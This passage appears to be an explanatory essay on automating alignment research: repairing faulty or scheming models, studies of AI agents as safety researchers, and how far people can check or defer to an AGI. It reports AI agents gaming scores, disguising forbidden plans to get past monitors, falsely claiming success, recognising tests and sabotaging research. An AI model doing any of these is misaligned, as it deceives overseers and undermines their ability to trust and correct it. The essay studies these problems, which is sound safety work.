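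This could fail at the start, if researchers cannot get their methods working even on weak schemers, or suddenly, if one step up in capability changes too much at once. Greenblatt thinks the most likely problem is that the methods lose some of their effectiveness with each step and researchers cannot fully restore it, because stronger schemers are harder to catch and take more resources to study. For example, if the methods lost a tenth of their effectiveness at each of ten steps, about 35% would remain.

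Some of this is easier in the period before release, because once a powerful AI is available, experiments on weaker ones are relatively cheap and AIs can do much of the work. But if the developer leaves all the experiments until then, it may already be running a schemer while it does them.

Researchers would have some evidence that a repair transfers if it worked on faulty models that another team had made by different methods and kept secret from them. They would have more evidence if they settled the details of the repair in advance and it then worked on a stronger model without adjustment. If they had to adjust it for each model, its success on the latest one would be weaker evidence that it would work on the next.

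Once researchers have the AGI, they can also plant faults in copies of it. This would let them test their detectors and repairs on a system of the right size and ability, and estimate what share of faults the detectors miss. *Calibrating alignment evals* explains that a 97% pass rate means far less if a test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%. But planted faults may be shallower than natural ones, so the real catch rate could be lower than the measured one.

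The best evidence would come from a fault that arose naturally in the AGI itself. Suppose researchers trace such a fault to particular training tasks. They could go back to an earlier saved version and train it twice, once with those tasks and once without. If the fault returned only with the tasks, that would be good evidence that the tasks caused it. The researchers should then look for the fault in real work, with detectors that weren't used to choose the repair. Several runs of each kind would be better than one, since Mallen and Hebbar's results varied widely with the random starting point.

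Researchers have to detect a naturally occurring fault before they can study it or test repairs on it. If an AGI schemes too well for anyone to notice, researchers can test their repairs only on faults they planted and on weaker models that scheme.

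## Having AI do alignment research

Finding a repair for a faulty AI usually takes many attempts, and human researchers can make only so many in a few months. A developer with an AGI could have copies of the system do much of this work. They might take on several jobs:

- They could run experiments, which means writing the code, starting the training runs, fixing whatever breaks and collecting the results.
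- They could build evaluations, for example by turning a few records of a fault into many situations that provoke it.
- They could do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, mention an automated red-teaming system, GPT-Red, that found ways to slip malicious instructions into OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.
- They could write training data, such as examples of a model admitting a mistake.
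- They could propose new training methods and revise them after seeing how well they work.

Current models can already do parts of each of these jobs. They do best when a computer can score the result, because they can then try an idea, check the score and try again without waiting for a person.

### One research cycle

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which teams of AI agents looked for ways to reduce known faults in small models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe how the teams worked. Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, with instructions for reproducing each one. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the same fault at the same time. Each of them repeated this cycle:

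1. The agent starts a new session and reads its notes on what it has already tried.
2. It reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods.
3. It describes its choice in a short paper that covers the reasoning, the data and the training settings. It cannot change the paper after seeing the results, so it cannot invent a justification afterwards.
4. One monitoring AI reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another rejects code that does not match the paper.
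5. The agent's program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
6. A separate program tests the trained model and returns the scores. The agent never sees the test questions.
7. The agent posts its results and code to a forum that the other four can read, and begins again.

In one typical paper, an agent tried to reduce a small model's sycophancy, its habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The model would answer a question, and a scripted user would object. The model would then write two replies, one that kept to its answer and one that gave in, and training would teach it to prefer the first.

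A team of AI agents worked for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped rising, and tested roughly 150 methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents would cost $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the chips and the monitors. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for one idea that took eight hours.

### The ten faults and how the agents' work was scored

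Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that other researchers had studied widely. For each one, the agents tried to raise a small model's scores on three to five public tests. The agents knew the names of these tests. They also knew that an additional test would check whether the repair worked more broadly, but they didn't know its name or contents.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Additional test |
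|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | Questions with false assumptions and repeated pressure |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | A new family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | Text-based games the agents had not used |
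| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when pressured | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
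| Reward hacking | Exploits the way a task is scored | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

The study's main measure is "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

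A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests using the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If the model does not improve at all on one test, the combined score is zero.

A model can also become safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. They measured that ability with 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests.

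These checks were too small to detect moderate damage. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They still passed because the checks used so few questions that a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points before the researchers could distinguish it from chance. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the checks rule out a collapse. A company selling the model would probably want to detect much smaller losses.

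### What the agents achieved

The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the additional test.

The researchers then audited the models with Petri, a tool that rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. They had not used Petri to choose the methods, which makes it a fairer test. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had practised on.

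This success depended on having several tests. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one test to improve, it closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and lost 12% on the other. For three teams that worked on jailbreaks with one test each, almost none of the improvement carried over to tests they had not used.

Even with several tests, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5, where lower is better. The winning method lowered it to 5.7 and a method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered it to 5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. A method near the bottom of the ranking raised it to 8.1, even though it had slightly improved the score on the agents' own tests. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, so they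 could not tell whether progress had really stopped above the middle of the ranking.

A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated the format of a test in their training data, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from a cheating attempt. The agents often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about an AI that tries harder to hide cheating or sabotage.

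The study was first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers can already describe and measure. The first version also said that the winning methods preserve general ability, while the later one says they "largely" preserve it.

### The comparison with human researchers

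Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people had to submit a design without testing it, while the agents could test a design, see what went wrong and change it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, some of which were high partly by luck. With more time, resources and incentive, researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas.

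The size of the agents' lead on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. In its summary, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six people closed 20% on average. But the agents' figure uses the best of many attempts in each run, while the human figure averages one attempt per person. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

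Those two methods both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. At least for this fault, the agents' advantage may have come mostly from being able to test and adjust an idea that a person also had.

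Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in each of 30 new runs. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, all the agents had read a survey of methods that came largely from human research, and they relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used versions of one published technique. The experiment therefore shows only that one more human idea made little difference.

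Selecting for originality had mixed results. In two additional runs, a judge rejected any proposal that wasn't surprising enough. The new winning method for power seeking did much better in the audit than the earlier winner, but the new one for sycophancy did worse.

### Earlier experiments, and results on larger models

Anthropic had tried automated researchers on a different problem in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how a weak AI could train a stronger one, which resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Their score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

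Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another promising one failed on programming.

One of the agents' leading methods had scored 0.78 on small models. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not adapted the method well.

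The agents also found ways to cheat that no researcher had predicted. For example, an agent could change its answer to one test question and see whether its total score rose, which revealed the correct answer. This trick would not have worked in the later study, where agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers. Chen and colleagues also kept the additional test where the agents could not read it.

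The two studies had conflicting results on whether agents need help choosing a direction. In the earlier one, giving each agent a different broad starting direction led to faster progress and a better final score. In the later one, giving each of five agents a detailed proposal based on a different human idea made no difference, because the agents soon returned to similar methods. The level of detail, the problems, and the models all differed between the studies, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

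Chen and colleagues also tried larger models. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight chips and tried to reduce ten faults at once. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one.

The agents could have reached better safety scores by making the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers anticipated this, so they checked for it and rejected such models. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected attempts failed this check. The best rejected attempt scored 48 on combined safety, and the best one that passed scored 22.

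On the larger model, the agents found their winning method with 80 hours left. They tested 112 more versions and found nothing better. This would fit, on a small scale, Bostrom's prediction of fast early progress followed by a slowdown. It may just reflect the limits of these agents, or of the methods they thought to try.

### Repeating the process on new models

Researchers outside Anthropic have also done some testing of automated repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work in China, later used A3 for comparison in experiments on four models. It reduced successful attacks of a familiar type on all four. It was less effective against X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several messages and had not been used in training. The average share of successful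 X-Teaming attacks fell only from 86% to 69%.

Their own system, ReSI, brought that figure down to 31%. The name stands for recursive safety improvement, and the system works in rounds:

1. Three red-teaming methods attack the current model, and ReSI keeps the attacks that succeed.
2. It uses samples of these attacks in small, cheap trials of several training methods.
3. It trains full versions with the most promising methods and adjusts them if they fail to improve safety or do too much damage.
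4. It selects the safest version that still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as the original model. This version becomes the target for the next round.

The process stopped after one to three successful rounds, depending on the model, because no new version passed the checks. As in Anthropic's study, the checks protected only what they measured. One model, Ministral, lost about five percentage points on a scientific reasoning test and three on a general knowledge test, neither of which was used for selection.

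ReSI is recursive only in a limited sense, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The target model changes each round, but the search procedure and the tests stay the same, and the AI doing the research does not improve. That AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the targets included models from 2026. An older model may have been enough because the system gave it a fixed set of attacks, methods and adjustments to choose from.

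### Research without a score

Agents have done much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors judged the agents' work.

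The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. The authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have favoured their own approaches. But the agents ran on Opus 4.8, which beat the human ideas in Anthropic's August study, so the model's general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. In that study, people had already decided what to measure and what would count as success.

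OpenAI's account of its own research suggests a similar division of labour. In September 2026, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed even with help.

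OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend a day on an experiment that a person would have recognized as pointless. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028, a system that Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions.

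### What the experiments leave untested

The scored experiments give fairly good evidence that current agents can improve a model when people supply several sound tests and each attempt requires few resources. A developer could prepare by building such tests before it has an AGI. Wen and colleagues expect that designing evaluations will become the main obstacle as agents take over proposing ideas and running experiments.

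That preparation does little for faults nobody has seen before. Anthropic, for example, noticed the rare cover-ups by Mythos Preview only after staff had begun using the model. An automated researcher would have had no score to improve until somebody noticed the problem and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation of models, using the faults of earlier generations as practice. They also suggest building a system that turns a few records of a new fault into a realistic test.

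People also chose the problems in all the scored experiments, so the experiments did not test whether an agent that reduces sycophancy would recognise when sycophancy is the wrong problem to work on. Before release, the choice of problem could matter more than the quality of any single repair, because a developer might have time to investigate only a few of its AGI's faults.

There has been only an early trial of an AI doing alignment research on a system as capable as itself. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models were close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a capability index. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released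 version of Opus 4.8.

The winning solution used about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, but that training has to deal with many more faults than the ten in the experiment. Sonnet 5 also chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would normally want to do.

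An AGI might also recognise when it is being audited. The two larger open models in the August study showed almost no sign of this, but Mythos Preview often privately considered whether it was being tested. In the trial with Sonnet 5, the researchers rejected solutions that increased signs of test recognition. This check is less useful if a model can recognise a test without showing it, because the agents could then raise the model's score without making it safer outside tests.

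How quickly AI agents could do this research is also uncertain. The August agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour. If each attempt took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to make the same number. A developer with enough chips could run all 150 attempts at once and finish in a week, but the agents could not learn from one attempt before starting the next. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem for faults that appear only when an AI works for days at a time. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

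A developer could test some of this before it has an AGI by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with safety problems. It could give agents only the original records of a fault that its staff have recently discovered and explained but not published, and ask them to find the cause and a fix. The staff could then compare the agents' explanation with their own and test the fix on incidents the agents had not seen. If the agents repeatedly succeeded, the developer would have more reason to expect an AGI to help with faults that have no ready-made test.

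## Checking research that people cannot fully judge

If an AI researcher claims to have made a model less sycophantic, the developer can test the claim. An AGI would also make claims that nobody could test in time. It might report that a list of dangers is complete, or that a training method will still work on a much more capable system. People would have to read the reasoning and decide whether they believed it.

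In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can tell whether it is good. Some projects try to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Others are like ordinary science, where no single number measures success but researchers can check their ideas by experiment or mathematical proof. The third kind is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the future and some political debates.

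Work can require deep thought without being conceptual in this sense. Relativity changed how physicists understood space and time, but they could test its predictions.

Much alignment research is ordinary science by this standard. For example, one group trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Carlsmith thinks such work has an advantage over biology, because researchers can look inside a model, change what they find there and repeat experiments at computer speed. People have a much worse record of settling conceptual questions, such as what new dangers might exist, what an agent is, what is wrong with methods that nobody can test yet, and how safe a system is given many different kinds of evidence.

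In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that ordinary science needs conceptual work too. The reader had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals between nerve cells. Repeating the experiments behind them would only have produced the same two figures. The reader's explanation was that one experiment relied on a false assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that somebody has to think of such an explanation, but that researchers can then test it.

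The reader answered that this works only for problems somebody has pointed out. People can usually confirm a gap that an AI finds in a paper, but when it finds none, they can't confirm that the paper has no gaps. Carlsmith thought people trying to automate other kinds of research would face much the same difficulty. But a safety case depends unusually heavily on being complete, since one overlooked danger can make it wrong.

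### Judging the result and judging how it was produced

Someone could check a string theory textbook's accuracy by trying to follow its claims, or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and notes that people usually combine them. For example, a detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could more easily invent it.

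AIs might help people judge results that they could not judge alone, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. For example, the AIs could split a question into smaller ones or argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Carlsmith doesn't know how far this can go. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AIs debate it. Human experts might have just as much trouble judging superhuman research. He expects research at the level of the best human experts to be substantially easier to check.

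Researchers can evaluate the process by studying whether good work on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which would be some evidence of how well it would do on level 3. They could also examine the model's internals for signs that it is really trying. A scheming AI could do well at level 2 and cheat at level 3, so this evidence is much stronger if the developer has already ruled out scheming.

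### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith proposes starting with research that experiments can check. Once AIs did this as well as top human experts, a developer could use them to run a huge number of experiments on the methods of evaluation themselves. It could then use the best methods to judge conceptual work. He suggests several experiments:

- Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to arrive at the same results.
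- They could have one AI argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and see which convinces a judge who doesn't know the subject.
- They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and see whether AI help enables those people to notice.
- They could ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.

The plan requires the developer to build an AI that does good conceptual research before its own staff have done much of that research. This may sound circular, but Carlsmith compares it to building an AI physicist, which would not necessarily require its builders to do a lot of physics.

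He has other reasons for optimism. Like Leike, he thinks the AI only has to match the best human researchers. Companies that want AIs to cure diseases or plan business strategies also need to judge work that they can't easily measure, so they will spend money on solving similar problems.

But Carlsmith also sees limits to how much companies' efforts will help. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after a failed safety case. Companies may also not solve these problems for biology until their systems are already dangerous. One commenter added that a company can eventually judge its capabilities work by revenue, while people have to judge alignment themselves and may be wrong. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be easier to automate.

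Carlsmith's experiments would be most useful for rejecting bad methods. If physicists can't get the right answers about string theory by listening to AI debates, a developer has little reason to trust a debate about whether its AGI is safe. Success would be harder to interpret. Nobody knows the right answer about the AGI, as the experimenters do for string theory, so someone still has to judge whether the two cases are similar enough, which is itself a conceptual question. A developer can reduce the difference between the test cases and the real one by trying each method in many fields, including some where experts often disagree, and can start before it has an AGI.

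### How honest research could give the wrong answer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that a developer could become confident that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. The AIs they consider may cheat on individual tasks but have no hidden plan.

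A developer might use each generation of AI to work out how to align the next. The research would end in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. This might be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. To justify a release, the assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that of 100 systems given a 1% risk, about one is scheming. If the next system will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough.

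Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a very capable AI is aligned, since they can't safely let it try to take over. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge what the results imply.
2. Someone has to combine many such results into one estimate. The results may share assumptions, and it is hard to tell how much this matters.
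3. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of judgement. An AI that learns from their approval will produce work that looks right to them, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones they overlook.
4. Nobody may discover these errors until the developer has deployed a misaligned system.

The third premise does not apply to some tasks that lack a clear rule. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't explain exactly how, so people can reliably train an AI to recognize one. They have more trouble judging whether they can learn anything about an AGI from an experiment on a small faulty model.

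The fourth premise separates alignment from most science, where later work often corrects mistakes. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and the mistake endangered nobody. A mistaken safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

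This premise is weaker for systems that can't yet do irreversible harm. Anthropic, for example, could still correct Mythos Preview after early tests missed its worst behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can test methods on weaker models, but worry that those methods will stop working on systems more capable than people.

Keeping people in charge of the final assessment would only partly help. An AI that searches for failures in another model chooses which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to present the results. A person who reads only its summary relies on all of those choices.

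### Ten studies with a flaw in common

Studies can share a weakness, just as Bowman's detectors could. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If there is also a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all wrong, such as a false assumption about how models behave, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 5%.

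Each study can still look as reliable as before. If it has a 5.3% chance of being wrong when there is no common flaw, its total chance of being wrong is still 10%.

Suppose also that the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. A study that goes wrong misses a schemer, and no study wrongly accuses an aligned system. If m is the chance that every study would miss a schemer, the risk that remains when they all find nothing is:

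risk = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

| Studies that find nothing | Remaining risk if errors are independent | Remaining risk with a 5% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.2% |

With a 5% chance of a common flaw, almost all the benefit comes from the first two studies. An eleventh study that did not depend on the shared assumption would be far more valuable than 90 more that did. If it also had a 10% chance of missing a schemer and found nothing, the remaining risk would fall to about 0.12%. But to design such a study, a developer would first have to know which assumption the others shared. It would also have to guess the chance of a common flaw, which almost entirely determines the result. If that chance were 1% instead of 5%, ten studies would leave a risk of 0.25%.

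Bowkis and colleagues expect studies to share flaws when the AIs have the same weights and training, the human reviewers have the same biases, or the studies use the same methods. Some of these connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same tool to examine a model's internals, but others don't appear when people compare studies in pairs. For example, if each of three studies is wrong half the time but the number of wrong studies is always odd, the errors in any two look unrelated. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if their errors were independent.

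The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every study that assumed it couldn't may become invalid at once.

A commenter on the paper's online summary, also called *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, pointed to a similar case in finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans using models that estimated how likely the loans were to fail together, based on data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each model was correct for those conditions, but when they changed, the combined result was catastrophically wrong. The commenter doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have prevented this, because nobody involved had an incentive to question which evidence the models used.

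### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

Human research has common flaws too. Besides the effect of training on human approval, Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why research by AIs may be worse:

- AIs can make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. An AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.
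- Copies of one AI are more alike than human researchers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.
- AIs can produce far more research than people can check for hidden connections, and reviewers may feel pressure to read it quickly.
- Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

One mistake can also spread. If an AI invents a flawed measure of alignment and other AIs try to improve models' scores on it, all of their research will contain the same flaw.

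Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues predict that later errors will be harder to catch, but they do not estimate how often these would ruin a safety assessment. Using AIs also makes some checks easier, because a developer can cheaply have one AI repeat another's experiment.

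Another commenter thought the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence, because people who know that AI research contains many errors will trust it less, even if they can't tell which parts are wrong. Millions of AI papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human papers would. The errors would mainly slow progress.

This could protect a cautious developer, but it would not restrain one that already wanted to release its system. As the commenter noted, weak evidence leaves people close to their original beliefs. Suppose the research justifies dividing the odds of scheming by three. An executive who began with an estimate of 2% should end at about 0.7%, while a safety researcher who began at 40% should end at about 18%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they still disagree about whether to release the system.

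### Remedies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AIs for judgements that people can't reliably grade, one of which is to train an AI on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing better ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the wrong thing. To confirm that the skill had carried over, people would also need either a good theory of how AIs generalise or a way to grade the harder task.

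Scalable oversight might make this possible by splitting a safety assessment into questions that people can answer. Some of those questions would still be difficult, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately faulty model reveals about the real system. Existing methods also rely on the answers being easy to combine, as in a logical proof, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten studies, people could correctly judge that each study has a 10% chance of error and still miss the flaw that the studies share.

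The paper suggests research that could begin before anyone has an AGI:

- Researchers could give AIs the records of completed projects that are newer than their training data, then compare how well AIs and people continue the work.
- They could ask AIs to forecast groups of related events, to see whether they allow for the connections.
- They could have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain the same information. A separate AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much information they had kept.
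- One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tried to find them with AI help.

An AI could also just pick out the most important existing papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan for testing reviewers. Safety researchers would receive faulty AI work without knowing it was faulty. If they missed simple errors, they would probably miss subtle ones too. The author no longer thinks most of the plan works in its current form, but believes something similar might. As with planted faults in models, the planted errors might be easier to find than natural ones.

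Two commenters on the paper's summary suggested practical tools. One, who tests AI that operates in the physical world, thought checking a system's behaviour across many situations was easier than the paper implied, because engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations they have tested and keep searching for kinds they left out. The commenter conceded that these methods don't let engineers prove that the list of situations is complete, decide whether a test is relevant to alignment, or combine related evidence.

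The other commenter had tried to build an interface that shows which assumptions and data several AI projects share. If three projects used the same faulty dataset, a reader could see that all three were unreliable. The commenter had not yet made a version that they found useful themselves.

### Whether AIs can evaluate values

A stronger claim is that people cannot safely automate the evaluation of value alignment, meaning whether an AI has the values it should have. Before anyone can test this, someone has to decide what counts as misaligned. For example, when a user asks an AI to help hide an illness from their family, a test can measure how often the AI helps, but not whether helping is right. If people let an AI decide that too, they have no independent standard for checking its decision, and any mistake will affect every later test.

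This is a good reason not to let an AI choose the standard alone, but a weaker reason to keep AIs out of the work entirely. People could write the general principles, have several AIs apply them to thousands of cases, and review the cases where the AIs disagree. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that all the AIs made.

*Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* mentions an essay with a milder version of the claim, that people can't safely automate this work "without thinking about delegation and discretion". This version leaves room for automation. General principles never settle every case, so an AI that applies them needs some freedom to interpret them. Giving it that freedom might be reasonable if people could predict how it would handle unusual cases and correct its mistakes. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice, and Bowkis and colleagues worry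 most about the ones they don't.

### Whether human-only research avoids the problem

A developer that accepted these arguments might leave alignment research to people. This would remove some sources of error, because human researchers are not copies of each other and write fewer papers. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

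But human researchers also depend on proxies. They would still have to combine their results, and they too share theories, methods and blind spots. The calculation about ten studies is the same whether people or AIs wrote them. Bowkis and colleagues say that human alignment research also contains such errors, and claim only that automation will probably make them harder to find.

Human experts also disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky considered both of them honest, but people still couldn't tell who was right. Carlsmith notes that if such disagreements lasted through decades of further work, some of the people making critical decisions could easily still be wrong.

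Research by people alone would also take much longer, probably longer than a developer could delay releasing an AGI. A developer with only months could instead have people focus on the assumptions that most of the AGI's research shares. In the illustration, one study that did not depend on the shared assumption reduced the remaining risk by 90%. People could provide such a study only if they had not made the same assumption.

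## How far to rely on the system

A developer can choose how much of the AGI's research to trust without checking. Its staff could treat the AGI as an assistant and check all its work, treat it as a researcher and check only some of its work, or defer to it.

### One decision at three degrees of reliance

Suppose a developer has an AGI and must decide whether a more capable successor is safe to train.

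| | Checked assistant | Partly checked researcher | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AGI does | Runs the tests that staff ask for | Chooses and runs the tests, and writes the safety assessment | Does the safety work and decides whether to train the successor |
| What people do | Choose the questions, check every result they use, and decide | Repeat some experiments, read the argument, and decide | Set the general aim and read reports |
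| What could expose a false result | The staff's routine checks | A check that happens to cover it | Mostly other AIs |

An assistant's mistake affects the decision only if the staff miss it too, but their checking limits the pace.

An AGI whose work is only partly checked might run 200 experiments, with staff repeating ten chosen at random. If the AGI had falsified one result, staff would have a 5% chance of picking that experiment. If it had falsified 20, they would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating experiments also doesn't reveal whether the AGI left out a more important one. Reading the full record of a project may not solve these problems, since *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors often have trouble finding deliberate sabotage in such records.

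In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt describes full deference as trusting the AIs with everything, with no safeguards that would hold if they turned out to be badly misaligned. A developer can also defer in part, for example by trusting the AGI's research on training methods while people still decide whether to train its successor. Greenblatt doubts that leaving people only the final decisions makes deference much easier to do safely. If people base those decisions on advice they cannot judge, the advice still has to be good.

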